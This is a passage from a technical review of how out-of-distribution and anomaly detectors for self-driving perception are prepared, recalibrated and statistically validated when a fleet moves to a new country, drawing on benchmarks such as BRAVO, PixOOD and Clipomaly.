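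In a batch of $K$ inputs, WARDEN admits the $k$ most unusual ones, where $k$ is the largest number for which they all have an e-value of at least $K/(\delta k)$. Here $\delta$ is the permitted share of wrong admissions, set to 10%. Because $k$ cannot exceed $K$, every admitted input must have an e-value of at least 10, which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.006 or less.

In the main experiments, normal inputs never made up more than 11.1% of the gated store. The limit on wrongly admitted normal inputs holds even if an attacker chooses the outliers, because it depends only on how normal inputs compare with the reserve.

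The gate makes the outlier store safe but not useful. WARDEN ranks inputs by the original score, so the store cannot change its AUROC. Raising additional alarms from the store did not increase the median detection rate. Using the whole false-alarm allowance on the original score would have caught 11 percentage points more outliers, so on these data it was better to have no store.

WARDEN's gate is also too strict for isolated hazards. With the published settings of 64 inputs per batch and a reserve of 1,500, the highest possible e-value is about 72. Admitting one input alone would require an e-value of 640, so WARDEN admits none unless at least nine inputs in the same batch are extremely unusual.

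The gate's guarantee, like that of any conformal threshold, no longer holds when the OOD detector moves to a new site. If the reserve consisted of German street images, many ordinary Indian scenes would pass the gate, so the developer would first need a checked reserve from India.

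## Preparing a detector before the move: varied training data and pretrained features

Adapting an OOD detector at the new site is risky because the unlabelled images may contain the hazards it should flag. Developers can also prepare the detector before the move, while all their data is still labelled. They can train it on more varied images, or build it on a large pretrained model whose features already work on unfamiliar streets.

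### Two kinds of training that conflict

Domain generalisation means training a network to work in places absent from its training data. A simple version randomly changes the colours, contrast and sharpness of the training images so that the network learns to ignore such changes. Outlier exposure works against this because it trains the network to react to things that look different.

Gao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Generalize or Detect?*, measured how each kind of training affects the other's goal. They used networks trained on Cityscapes and two test sets. ACDC-POC has 200 real street scenes in bad weather or at night, with unknown objects drawn in by an image generator. MUAD has 240 computer-generated scenes. These are the results for DeepLabv3+, a pixel-level network:

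| Training | ACDC-POC, AP | FPR95 | mIoU | MUAD, AP | FPR95 | mIoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3.9% | 55.5% | 46.9% | 1.3% | 72.8% | 29.5% |
| Random distortions | 2.1% | 72.8% | 48.6% | 1.0% | 81.1% | 29.4% |
| RobustNet | 4.4% | 62.7% | 47.4% | 2.3% | 58.6% | 32.2% |
| PEBAL | 20.7% | 14.4% | 45.6% | 7.8% | 47.6% | 29.1% |
| Unknown objects and random distortions | 80.7% | 1.3% | 46.8% | 21.0% | 20.4% | 27.8% |
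| New method | 82.4% | 1.0% | 54.1% | 36.1% | 18.7% | 31.3% |

Random distortions helped the network label known classes on ACDC-POC but made unknown objects harder to find on both test sets. RobustNet, which suppresses features that vary with an image's style, avoided this trade-off on MUAD, where it improved all three measures.

The evidence for the opposite effect is weaker. PEBAL, which uses outlier exposure, labelled known classes slightly less accurately than the standard network. But its FPR95 was much lower, so the table doesn't show that its training caused more false alarms. The evidence for that is mainly example images, in which cars in unusual colours and pedestrians in unusual clothes got high OOD scores.

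Gao and colleagues argue that a network trained on both random distortions and pasted unknown objects can learn to treat any local oddity, including an oddly coloured car, as an unknown object. This is because the distortions change a whole image in the same way, while a pasted object changes only one part of it.

### Generating both shifts in one image

Their remedy is to train on images in which known objects look unusual and unknown objects are also present. An image generator produces them in four steps:

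1. Take the label map of a Cityscapes image, which marks the road, each car and so on, and paste in the outline of an object from outside the known classes.
2. Give the map to ControlNet, a version of the image generator Stable Diffusion that follows a label map. It draws an entirely new street scene with the same layout.
3. Vary the scene with a text prompt that names one of 100 cities, a type of weather, day or night, and the unknown object.
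4. Check the result automatically. If the object is missing, or looks like a known class to a separate segmentation network, discard the image and generate another.

This avoids a weakness of pasted photographs, where a network can learn to detect the edges of the paste instead of the unfamiliar object. *Anomaly-Aware Semantic Segmentation via Style-Aligned OOD Augmentation* (2023) uses a simpler fix, a style-transfer model that matches each pasted object to its background.

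The new scenes still have the layout of German streets. Naming an Indian city in the prompt may change the buildings and the light, but it cannot add dense traffic or remove the edge of the road, because the label map determines both.

### A loss with three parts

The network also gets a trainable OOD score. It starts out as the ordinary energy score, computed with a separate copy of the network's final weights, and training then changes that copy. Let $S_o$ be the score of an unknown pixel, $S_i$ that of a known pixel in an original image, and $S_c$ that of a known pixel in a generated image. Writing $[a]_+$ for $a$ if it is positive and 0 otherwise, the loss is

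$$L = \sum_{o,i} \big[\lambda_1 - (S_o - S_i)\big]_+ + \sum_{o,c} \big[\lambda_2 - (S_o - S_c)\big]_+ + \sum_{(c,i)} \big[\lambda_3 + (S_c - S_i)\big]_+$$

The first two sums raise the scores of unknown pixels above those of known ones, in both original and generated images. The third compares each original image with its generated counterpart and lowers the scores of known things that only look different.

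For DeepLabv3+, the margins $\lambda_1$, $\lambda_2$ and $\lambda_3$ are 10, 5 and 5. Suppose an unknown pixel scores 12, a road pixel scores 4, and the same road scores 9 in a generated snow scene. The three penalties are then 2, 2 and 10, so training mostly lowers the score of the snowy road. As written, the third penalty disappears only when the snowy road scores 5 below the original road, which goes further than the stated aim of giving both similar scores.

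The loss depends only on differences between scores, so adding a constant to every score would not change it. A developer still has to set the alarm threshold separately.

### Training in two stages

The first stage trains only the scoring weights and keeps the segmentation network frozen. The second stage also trains the feature layers, but the backbone, the largest part of the network, stays fixed. This stage adds the usual loss for labelling known classes. On generated images, the loss covers only the 80% of pixels with the smallest errors, because a large error often means that the image does not match its label map.

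The first stage alone roughly doubled the standard network's performance on the two tracks of *SegmentMeIfYouCan*. The features evidently contained more information about unknown objects than the energy score used. Running both stages worked better than training everything at once. Gao and colleagues attribute this to a poor initial score disrupting the features.

### What the generated images contributed

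The generated images were of limited use without the new training method. The table gives results on RoadAnomaly for two existing OOD detectors, Mask2Anomaly and RPL, which normally train on pasted photographs.

| Starting point | Change | AP | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mask2Anomaly | None | 79.7% | 13.5% |
| Mask2Anomaly | Generated images | 85.5% | 22.4% |
| Mask2Anomaly | Generated images and new training | 90.2% | 7.5% |
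| RPL | None | 71.6% | 17.7% |
| RPL | Generated images | 72.5% | 21.9% |
| RPL | Generated images and new training | 74.6% | 16.1% |

With the old training, the new images raised FPR95 for both, and RPL's rose from 7.2% to 23.9% on the anomaly track's validation images. RPL's training relies on the original network's predictions, which were unreliable on the generated scenes. Adding generated images without changing the training method could therefore make an OOD detector worse.

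Another comparison used the new training method throughout and varied only the images. Adding unknown objects to otherwise unchanged scenes gave an AP of 83.7% on RoadAnomaly. Mixing in separate images with changed scenery raised this to 87.6%, putting both changes in the same image raised it to 89.1%, and drawing everything in one step raised it to 90.2%. Most of the gain came from varied scenery, which would also be the easiest part to copy.

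Removing parts of the training method mainly hurt the detection of unknown objects:

| Version | ACDC-POC, AP | MUAD, FPR95 | MUAD, mIoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 82.4% | 18.7% | 31.3% |
| Fixed energy score | 77.9% | 25.7% | 31.7% |
| Fixed target scores instead of differences | 75.7% | 24.6% | 32.7% |
| No selection of pixels | 78.0% | 22.6% | 31.7% |

On MUAD, each simpler version labelled known classes slightly better than the full method, so some of the conflict remains.

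The method's labelling gains were also uneven. Its mIoU was higher than RPL's at night (35.4% against 24.4%) but lower in fog (69.1% against 71.2%).

These are good results for bad weather and darkness, but they are weak evidence of how a detector would perform in a new city. Neither ACDC-POC nor MUAD tests a move to another country, even though the prompts name cities worldwide. The unknown objects in ACDC-POC also came from an image generator, which may favour a network trained on generated objects. The Indian benchmark of Laskar and colleagues would be a better test, because its unknown objects are real.

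### Modelling normal things in pretrained features

By contrast, *PixOOD* (Vojíř, Šochman and Matas, 2025) uses no examples of unknown objects. Vojíř and colleagues argue that using any stand-in for them means assuming what anomalies look like, and that an anomaly is by definition something nobody planned for.

The method relies on DINOv2, which stays frozen and turns each small patch of the image into 1,024 numbers. PixOOD then works as follows:

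1. For each known class, summarise the training patches by up to 1,000 representative feature vectors. A car needs many, because a wheel looks nothing like a windscreen.
2. Train a small classifier that gives each patch a logit for every class.
3. Describe a new patch by two numbers, its logit and its distance to the nearest representative. Call this pair $z$.
4. Fit a bell-shaped distribution to the pairs from normal training patches, and assume a very broad one for unknown objects. Compute the ratio

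$$r(z) = \frac{p(z \mid \text{normal})}{p(z \mid \text{unknown})}.$$

5. Convert the ratio into a score between 0 and 1. A score of 0.95 means that a threshold at this point would flag 5% of normal training patches.

On three road benchmarks, with only the road scored, combining the classifier's softmax score with the distance gave an average AP of 94.8%, compared with 73.9% for the softmax score alone and 81.1% for the distance alone. With a single average vector per class instead of up to 1,000 representatives, the AP was 88.1%.

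The 5% refers to the training data, so after a move it can be as wrong as any other reused threshold. It may be optimistic even before the move, because the same images were used to obtain the representatives, train the classifier and set the scale.

PixOOD comes in two versions. The older one models each class separately, so a developer can test only whether something is unlike road or pavement. The newer one models all classes together and works much better on whole images, averaging 76.8% AP on two benchmarks, compared with at most 55.2% for the separate models. The weak whole-image results in India probably came from the older version, although its results on the road hardly depended on the training country.

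Frozen features also make some updates easier. If a fleet operator wanted auto-rickshaws to count as normal, it could collect labelled patches of them and compute representatives for that class alone. It would still have to retrain the small classifier and recompute the scale, but DINOv2 would not change.

### The BRAVO challenge

The BRAVO challenge of 2024 compared pretrained models with specialised designs on a larger scale. *The BRAVO Semantic Segmentation Challenge Results in UNCV2024* (Vu, Valle and colleagues, 2024) describes nearly 100 submissions across two tracks. One track allowed training only on Cityscapes, while the other allowed up to seven datasets, including Mapillary Vistas and the India Driving Dataset.

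The organisers gave each entry two scores out of 100. The known-class score combines mIoU with measures of how well the network's confidence reflects its mistakes. The unknown-object score combines AUROC, AP and FPR95. The overall index is the harmonic mean of the two, which penalises entries that do well on only one.

| Entry | Allowed training data | Known classes | Unknown objects | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
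| DINOv2 with a linear decoder | Cityscapes | 69.8 | 88.1 | 77.9 |
| PixOOD with a ResNet-101 network | Cityscapes | 58.7 | 64.0 | 61.2 |
| InternImage-OOD | Several datasets | 69.3 | 57.1 | 62.6 |
| PixOOD | Several datasets | 52.3 | 72.7 | 60.8 |

The winning entry, described in *First Place Solution to the ECCV 2024 BRAVO Challenge* (Kerssies, de Geus and Dubbelman, 2024), was simple. It attached a single linear layer to DINOv2 and trained the whole model on Cityscapes. It used the softmax score as its OOD score and no stand-in unknown objects. Its lead over other teams may be smaller than it appears in the organisers' table, which omits a PixOOD entry that the paper lists with an index of 67.8.

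Allowing several training datasets brought no gain, which surprised the organisers. This is weak evidence about moving to a new city. The winning team's model appears only in the Cityscapes track, so the results don't show whether more data would have helped it. The test also resembled bad weather and a dirty lens more than a new country, because four of the six groups of test images were altered Cityscapes images, for which training on Indian or American streets helps little.

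Across the submissions, scores for known classes and unknown objects were uncorrelated (R = −0.05). As with UNO on the Indian streets, labelling cars and roads well did not mean that an entry would also find unknown objects.

The decoder can even move the two scores in opposite directions. When Kerssies and colleagues put the linear layer on the largest DINOv2 model, it scored 70.0 on known classes and 83.4 on unknown objects. With a Mask2Former decoder, the same model scored 49.7 and 92.1. The Mask2Former version labelled pixels slightly more accurately (78.2% mIoU against 77.6%), but its confidence predicted its own mistakes poorly. It would be a better fit for a fleet operator who mainly wants to find debris than for one who also wants a warning when the ordinary labels are wrong.

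Pretraining mattered more than size. Two small transformers, DINOv2 and DeiT III, had the same patch size and a linear decoder and differed mainly in their pretraining. DeiT III was pretrained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs.

| Small model | Index | mIoU | AP | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 69.9 | 66.5% | 58.9% | 20.2% |
| DeiT III | 54.1 | 44.9% | 30.0% | 38.6% |

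The small DINOv2 model also beat every entry from other teams in the organisers' tables. Larger versions helped up to a point, but the largest did slightly worse than the second largest. A vehicle with limited computing power might therefore get much of the benefit from a small model.

The comparison doesn't show which part of the pretraining helped. DINOv2 learned without labels from 142 million images, so its pretraining method and data both differ from DeiT III's.

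### Monitors that compare whole images

Foundation models can also be used to check a whole image at once. In *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving*, Keser, Orhan and colleagues (2025) use a foundation model to turn each Cityscapes training image into one feature vector. They estimate the density of these vectors across the feature space and flag a new image if its vector falls where the density is low. Their best density model, a normalising flow, learns a reversible mapping from the feature vectors to a standard normal distribution, whose density is easy to compute. The foundation model needs no further training, and the monitor needs no access to the perception network.

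All four monitors use a normalising flow. The threshold lets 95% of ordinary Cityscapes images pass. The table shows how many unfamiliar images also pass, so a lower number means a more sensitive monitor.

| Foundation model | Lost and Found | Dense artificial fog | RoadObstacle21 | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, ResNet | 37% | 21% | 0% | 0% |
| DINO, transformer | 59% | 9% | 0% | 7% |
| DINOv2, transformer | 54% | 70% | 1% | 0% |
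| Grounding DINO, Swin-B | 16% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

These monitors would flag an entire new city. Three of the four flagged practically every Indian image, and the fourth flagged 93%. Keser and colleagues count this as a success, which is right for a monitor of the operational design domain until the fleet is approved to drive in the new city.

The results also suggest that the monitors react more to the place and the camera than to the hazards. RoadObstacle21 shows Swiss and German roads, yet nearly all its images raised an alarm. Lost and Found has the same camera set-up as Cityscapes, and there the monitors missed between 16% and 59% of the images. Even on Lost and Found, some alarms may be reactions to an unfamiliar street. Running the monitors on images of the same streets without the objects would show how many.

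With DINOv2 features, the detector failed to flag 70% of the foggy images but flagged all of the Indian ones, so fog changed the features much less than a new country did. This insensitivity is useful in a network that has to find objects in fog, but it makes the features poorly suited to detecting the fog itself. The best foundation model for anomaly segmentation may therefore be a bad choice for detecting changes in driving conditions.

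The scores still help identify which images within the new country are harder for the network. Keser and colleagues used Grounding DINO to rank the Indian images by their similarity to Cityscapes, then measured how well a Cityscapes-trained network labelled them. Its mIoU was 43.6% on all the images, 46.9% on the more familiar half and 49.4% on the most familiar quarter. That improvement of about six points is too small to justify discarding three quarters of the images.

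A new threshold, or a density model refitted to ordinary Indian images, would stop the constant alarm without retraining the foundation model. It is unclear whether the refitted monitor would then detect a hazard on an Indian road. Researchers could test this on the Indian benchmark of Laskar and colleagues by fitting the monitor to the training images. They could then compare its scores on the validation images, which have no unknown objects, with its scores on the test images, which do have them.

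### Describing normal things in words

CLIP, one of these foundation models, learned from 400 million pairs of images and captions, so it can measure how well an image region matches a phrase. A developer can therefore define what is normal as a list of words and change the list without any training.

Reichard, Brasch and colleagues (2025), in *Language-Guided Open-World Anomaly Segmentation*, present such a method, Clipomaly. It starts with the names of the Cityscapes classes:

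1. Compare every pixel's features with every name on the list, and find regions where no name clearly wins.
2. Propose new names for these regions, using either an image-tagging model or a dictionary.
3. Keep the name that best matches the region's shape.
4. Segment the image again with the longer list. Pixels that get the new name count as unknown.

On RoadAnomaly, Clipomaly reached an AP of 84.7% and an FPR95 of 14.9% with the tagging model, and an AP of 76.5% and an FPR95 of 27.4% with the dictionary, which needs less computing power.

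The first step always treats the most uncertain tenth of an image as a starting point for unknown regions, even on an empty road. The last step can correct this by relabeling those pixels as a known class. It seems to do so on ordinary Cityscapes images, where the procedure lowered mIoU only from 69.8% to 69.6%. But the method's CLIP model was also trained on Cityscapes, and nobody has repeated the check in another country.

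*Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (Yan and Elger, 2026) uses text descriptions as a final check on whether an object is known. The method fills in the outline of the area that a Mask2Former network labels as road and looks for gaps inside it. It cuts out each gap and compares it with 19 phrases, such as "a photo of a normal car on the road". If one phrase matches with a confidence above 0.8, the object counts as known. Otherwise it gets a very high OOD score.

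Compared with Maskomaly, the method it builds on, this raised AP on Lost and Found from 17.2% to 67.4% and lowered FPR95 from 35.7% to 11.2%. Adding phrases such as "something unusual in a driving scene" raised AP to 75.0%. On RoadAnomaly, where many objects are large, it raised AP by only about two points and left FPR95 unchanged.

Yan and Elger's method needs no retraining, but it is tied to one trained network. Mask2Former divides its work among 100 numbered queries. Yan and Elger found that query 20 picks out the road, and their method also uses four queries, taken from Maskomaly, that respond to anomalies. If a fleet retrained the network for a new city, someone would have to find the right queries again. The road's outline may also be less reliable on Indian roads without a clear edge.

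Both lists of normal things consist of Cityscapes classes, and neither paper tests them in a new country. Neither list includes auto-rickshaws, so on an Indian street either method may raise an alarm on each one or accept it as a car. Adding "auto-rickshaw" to the list is an attractive fix, and Clipomaly allows it without further training.

The same fix is dangerous for other common objects. Cows are common on many Indian roads, but Laskar and colleagues rightly count animals near the road as hazards. If an operator adds "cow" to the list, the OOD detector will stop warning about a cow lying in the lane. Listing cars is safe because the main perception network detects them, but a network trained on Cityscapes has no class for cows. Before adding a word, the operator should check that some other part of the system handles the object.

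### What the pretrained models have already seen

Foundation models are trained on such large datasets that the test images may be among the training data. Keser and colleagues write that no leakage of test data influenced their results, but they also state that DINOv2's pretraining data includes Cityscapes and ACDC, a set of street images in bad weather. They argue that this doesn't matter because their best results came from CLIP and Grounding DINO. That is a reasonable defence of their own conclusions, but it doesn't cover other results obtained with DINOv2.

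BRAVO is the obvious concern, since five of its six groups of test images come from Cityscapes or ACDC. DINOv2 learned without labels, so it could not have memorised the right answers, but familiar scenes might still have given it an advantage. The two small models allow a rough check. If familiarity were the main reason for DINOv2's lead, the lead should be largest on those five groups. These are the combined scores that Kerssies and colleagues give for each group:

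| Test images | DINOv2 | DeiT III |
|---|---|---|
| *SegmentMeIfYouCan* | 83.1 | 50.1 |
| Cityscapes with added objects | 68.6 | 58.5 |
| ACDC | 66.9 | 58.8 |
| Cityscapes with raindrops | 72.9 | 65.6 |
| Cityscapes with replaced backgrounds | 70.2 | 65.1 |
| Cityscapes with lens flare | 70.6 | 71.4 |

The lead was by far the largest on the one group that comes from neither dataset, so familiar street images are unlikely to be the main explanation. The check isn't conclusive, because *SegmentMeIfYouCan* includes images from the web, some of which could also have been in the pretraining data.

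The unknown objects are probably familiar to the pretrained models too. Grounding DINO was trained on large collections of labelled everyday objects, including COCO, and Reichard and colleagues acknowledge that CLIP's pretraining covers diverse concepts. In these tests, an object is "unknown" if it has no label in the driving data, even if the model saw similar objects during pretraining.

For a vehicle, this is mostly an advantage, since sofas and ladders do fall off lorries and the web has many pictures of both. But benchmark results may overstate performance on objects that are rare online, such as a locally built handcart or a torn piece of machinery. A fleet operator can check this by including photos of such objects, taken on its own roads, in its tests of the moved detector.

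## Resetting and checking a moved detector with a small labelled sample

Fleet operators still have to test whether an OOD detector works after a move, no matter how its developer prepared it. A few hundred test objects and some weeks of driving can be enough, but only if the test uses the threshold that the vehicle will use.

### Why benchmark metrics cannot approve a move

AP and AUROC use labels from the target to sweep through thresholds, and FPR95 uses them to set one, but the vehicle runs with one fixed threshold. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for reinforcement learning agents, also distinguishes ranking scores well from working at a single threshold.

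Deng (2026), in *Distribution-free false-alarm calibration and chance-corrected spatial evaluation for industrial anomaly detection*, tested systems that detect small defects in factory products. Deng set each threshold using 150 defect-free images, allowing at most 10% false alarms. Across three random splits of the data, one system's AUROC averaged 97.4% and varied by only about 0.6 points, but the share of small defects it caught ranged from 45.5% to 87.9%.

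The useful figures for a moved OOD detector are the false alarms per hour or kilometre and the share of unknown objects missed. A developer should report both at the original threshold, to show how the move affected performance, and again after recalibration, to show whether a new threshold is enough to fix any problems.

False-alarm rates per image are easy to misread because the number of false alarms per hour also depends on how often images are taken. *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network* (2026), which monitors data sampled every 10 seconds, sets a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, which it calculates as roughly one false alarm every three hours. For a camera that takes 10 images per second, the same rate means 36 false alarms an hour if each image counts separately.

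To count events instead of images, a tester could define an alarm as a flagged region that lasts at least half a second, and count it once until the region disappears. An object counts as missed if no alarm has started by the time the vehicle must begin to brake. In some of the tests in *OOD-RL-Bench*, detectors separated normal from abnormal situations well but were slow to cross their thresholds. On a road, such a detector would warn too late despite its good AUROC.

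### Recalibrating on ordinary driving

To recalibrate, the developer runs the unchanged OOD detector on ordinary recordings from the target, sorts the scores, and sets the threshold so that only the permitted share of scores lies above it. Labelling the sample means checking that the recordings are ordinary.

Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025), in *A Few Large Shifts*, measured how well a new threshold restores the false-alarm rate. This was not a driving test. Their detector looks for adversarial inputs, which are images that an attacker has altered slightly to fool a classifier, and they used the small photographs of CIFAR-10. They set a threshold for 5% false alarms on unaltered images, then changed harmless images in five ways:

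| Change to harmless images | False alarms, old threshold | False alarms, new threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 5.2% | 5.4% |
| Contrast | 4.7% | 4.5% |
| Blur | 6.5% | 5.0% |
| Noise | 35.0% | 5.2% |
| Pixelation | 78.8% | 4.9% |

The new thresholds worked well even where the old one had failed completely, but the comparison includes no detection rates for them. After pixelation, the threshold had to rise above the scores of most harmless images, and it may have risen above those of many attacks too. As in the earlier example of threshold drift, false alarms can return to 5% while detection gets much worse.

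A small sample is enough to get close to the target false-alarm rate on average. When Yun and colleagues repeatedly drew 100 calibration images at random, the rate averaged 5.3%, but one threshold in 20 gave 8.3% or more. With 1,000 images, one in 20 gave 6.2% or more.

A guarantee for the particular threshold in use requires more data. If the developer sets the threshold at the highest of $n$ independent ordinary scores, the chance that the true false-alarm rate exceeds a target $\alpha$ is at most $(1-\alpha)^n$. Keeping this chance below 5% requires 59 scores for a target of 5%, 299 for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%. Deng points out that 150 images therefore cannot support a claim of a 1% false-alarm rate, whichever threshold one picks.

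Separate thresholds for different conditions can also help. *Robust Logical Anomaly Detection under Capture Shifts via Synthetic Anomalies* (2026), another study of factory inspection, suggests monitoring the lighting and camera position and choosing the threshold accordingly. A fleet could use one threshold for day and another for night. This works if every score is higher at night, but not if hazards and ordinary scenes get the same scores at night, because no threshold can then separate them. The study found a similar loss of separation in one of the methods it tested. Each extra threshold needs its own calibration sample.

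### Successive frames are not separate trials

These sample sizes assume independent trials, but consecutive camera frames are far from independent. A parked handcart that causes a false alarm may stay in view for six seconds, and the 60 frames flagged in that time, at 10 frames per second, are one event. Sixty frames of the same empty street without an alarm are also little more evidence than one.

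Survey statisticians have a rule of thumb for this. If $n$ frames come from scenes of $m$ frames each, and $\rho$ is the correlation between frames of the same scene, the effective number of frames is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}.$$

With 6,000 frames from 100 scenes and a correlation of 0.5 between frames within each scene, the effective sample size is only about 200. The correlation is hard to know in advance, so it is safer to follow Deng's advice and use whichever unit is independent for both calibration and analysis.

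*Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) sets the threshold for a two-armed robot's failure detector from one score per run. To get that score, it smooths the scores within the run, giving the most weight to the latest ones, and takes the maximum. A false-alarm rate of 5% then means that 5% of normal runs contain a false alarm, however long each run lasts.

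A fleet could treat each ten-minute stretch of driving as a run and record the detector's highest score in it. Setting the threshold at the highest of 59 such scores, from about 10 hours of driving, supports the claim that at most 5% of stretches, or about one every 200 minutes, contain a false alarm. Neighbouring stretches share weather and light, so the 59 should come from different days and roads.

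Using maxima also reduces the labelling, because only the highest scores affect the threshold. Instead of watching all 10 hours, reviewers can start with the highest-scoring stretch, exclude any real hazard, and continue downwards until the highest remaining score belongs to something ordinary. They would not notice a hazard that scored low. This doesn't distort the threshold, but it means the review doesn't measure how often the detector misses hazards.

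### How many objects and how many hours

If an OOD detector catches 95% of unknown objects, the chance that it catches 59 in a row is $0.95^{59}$, or 4.8%. Catching 59 out of 59 therefore supports a detection rate of at least 95%, with 95% confidence.

This test is cheap but harsh, since a single miss fails it. Larger samples can allow a few misses and still support the same claim. They also make it more likely that a good OOD detector passes:

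| Objects | Misses allowed | Chance of passing if the true rate is 98% | If it is 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 0 | 30% | 55% |
| 93 | 1 | 44% | 76% |
| 153 | 3 | 63% | 93% |

A developer who plans for only 59 labelled objects should expect to fail the check about half the time, even with an OOD detector that misses one object in a hundred.

If a detector has a small probability $p$ of a false alarm on each of $n$ independent trials, the chance of seeing none is $(1-p)^n$, or about $e^{-np}$. This falls to 5% when $np$ is about 3, so seeing no false alarms in $n$ trials gives a 95% upper bound of about $3/n$ on the rate. The same bound applies with $n$ in hours if false alarms arrive independently at a steady rate. Thirty hours without a false alarm support the claim that the rate is at most one in ten hours. The same claim takes about 47 hours if there is one false alarm and 63 if there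 are two.

A detector can have a high overall detection rate and still miss every object of some kind. If 56 of the 59 objects were large and in daylight, the result is almost no evidence that the detector would notice a brick at night. Testers should therefore report results separately by size, distance, light and sensor. Two sizes, three distances, two light conditions and two sensors make 24 combinations, which would require 1,416 objects at 59 each. However, a single drive towards an object covers every distance, and the camera and LiDAR can record it together. Only the four combinations of size and light need separate drives, so 236 drives are enough.

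Requiring every group to pass makes the test even harder to pass. An OOD detector that catches 99% of objects in each group would pass in all four groups only 9% of the time with 59 objects per group. With 153 objects and three misses allowed per group, it would pass 75% of the time.

### Thresholds from human feedback

A fleet can also keep adjusting the threshold after the move, using labels from people who review its inputs. Vishwakarma, Lin and Vinayak (2024), in *Taming False Positives in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Human Feedback*, designed such a method to limit missed unknowns. (They call these misses "false positives", the reverse of the usage here.) It works as follows:

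1. At first, people label every input.
2. From the scores of the unknowns found so far, the method estimates the share that each possible threshold would miss, and adds a safety margin.
3. Once some threshold keeps the estimate plus the margin below 5%, the method uses the one that flags the fewest inputs.
4. People keep labelling all flagged inputs and a random 20% of the rest, and the method updates the threshold. The random checks are necessary because otherwise nobody would ever see a missed unknown.

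The right threshold here depends only on the scores of unknown objects. If a new city raises the scores of ordinary streets, people have more false alarms to review, but the limit on misses still holds, which is safer than missing more unknown objects. The guarantee assumes that the distribution of unknown objects' scores stays the same, so a new camera or a different kind of debris can break it. After such a change, the method can use just the most recent unknown objects, but it then needs a wider margin.

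The first step could take a very long time on a road. In simulations, the method needed 1,770 labelled inputs to find its first safe threshold when 20% of inputs were unknown, and 14,167 when 2.5% were. Each sample contained about 354 unknowns. If 0.1% of inputs were unknown, finding that many would require about 354,000 labels. The method needs many more unknowns than the 59 in the simple test because its margin has to hold for every threshold at every moment, while the simple test checks one threshold once. A fleet could shorten the wait by supplying test objects itself.

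Two related methods change the score as well as the threshold. One of them, *ASAT* (Yamada, Vishwakarma and Vinayak, 2025), trains a small network on the labelled unknowns to improve the ranking. On CIFAR-10, it let through over 40% more of the normal images than adjusting the threshold of an energy score, with misses still limited to 5%. But when the kind of unknown changed, the retrained score at first missed more than the fixed one, because it had specialised in the old kind. Yamada and colleagues leave covariate shift to future work, so their results don't show how the method would handle a move.

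*Out-of-Distribution Learning with Human Feedback* (2024) includes both kinds of shift, since half of its unlabelled images were corrupted versions of known classes and a tenth were unknown textures. Retraining with 100 labels gave an FPR95 of 22.2%, 1,000 gave 4.9% and 2,000 gave 3.6%, so most of the benefit came from the first thousand. Hazards would make up far less than a tenth of road images, so a fleet would probably have to label far more images to find enough of them.

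### Where the unknown objects come from

Recordings of ordinary driving rarely contain enough hazards for any of these tests. To get more examples, developers can place objects on a closed road, insert them into images, or search the fleet's logs.

Placed objects, like those in STU, give the best measurement of a new sensor. The real lens blurs them, the real LiDAR hits or misses them, and the testers know exactly where they are, so they can record the distance at which each alarm starts. But the closed roads used for these tests have little traffic and few shopfronts, so they are poor places to count false alarms. The result also applies only to the kinds of object on the testers' list. Even if the OOD detector finds the same mattress on 59 approaches, it may miss other objects.

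The position of the objects matters too. If testers always put them in the middle of the lane, an OOD detector that often flags that part of the road will appear to find them. Deng checked for this by comparing the alarms in each image with the defect's outline in that image, and then with outlines from other images. In one case, an alarm overlapped the correct outline in 68.7% of images and the wrong ones in 68.0%, so the usual position of defects could explain nearly all the apparent hits. Testers on a road can vary the objects' positions and include approaches with no object.

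Inserting objects into recorded scenes is much cheaper than placing real ones on a road. A developer can add the same crate to a thousand street scenes from the target city and gradually change its size or distance to find where detection fails. But this does not show how the new sensor would record a real crate. An OOD detector may also react to the edges of the insertion or, in LiDAR data, to the missing shadow, as Kösel and colleagues warned. Detecting inserted objects should therefore not count towards approval, though missing one is a good reason to test that kind of object on a road.

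Logs contain the hazards that vehicles meet in real traffic, in roughly the right proportions. But if people search the logs using the OOD detector's own alarms, they find only objects it detected, and the measured detection rate is 100%. The search has to use another source, such as drivers' reports, hard braking or a review of randomly chosen recordings.

Suppose drivers reported 30 objects and the OOD detector had flagged 24 of them, which suggests a detection rate of 80%. If it flagged 40 real objects in total, the logs probably contain about 50 (40 / 0.8). This estimate assumes that drivers and the detector miss objects independently. Both are likely to miss small dark objects at night, so the true detection rate is probably lower than 80%.

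Logs from the old fleet also show the old platform's view. A bus operator can use them to choose which objects to put on the list, but not to determine what the bus's sensors would have recorded.

### Estimates without labels

*Unsupervised Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Zhang, Deng and Zheng, 2023) proposed a measure called Gscore to estimate performance from unlabelled data, which could avoid this work. It relies on the fact that the scores in a mixed test set often form two humps, one for normal images and one for unknown ones. The farther apart the humps are, the better the detection.

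The best version fits a bell curve to the scores of normal validation images. It then splits the unlabelled test set into images whose scores fit this curve and images whose scores don't, and fits a bell curve to each group. Gscore is the distance between these two curves,

$$G = (\mu_1 - \mu_2)^2 + (\sigma_1 - \sigma_2)^2,$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are their means and standard deviations. A linear regression then converts Gscore into a predicted AUROC or FPR95.

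The method worked well in the setting it was built for. The researchers collected 200 datasets of unknown images, from satellite photographs to vegetables, and mixed each with CIFAR-10. They fitted the regression on 150 and tested it on the other 50. It predicted FPR95, the share of unknown images accepted when 95% of normal ones pass, with a typical error of 3.5 to 4.5 percentage points for four OOD scores. Single predictions could be further off, as with one set of medical scans where the method predicted 37.5% and the true value was 26.8%.

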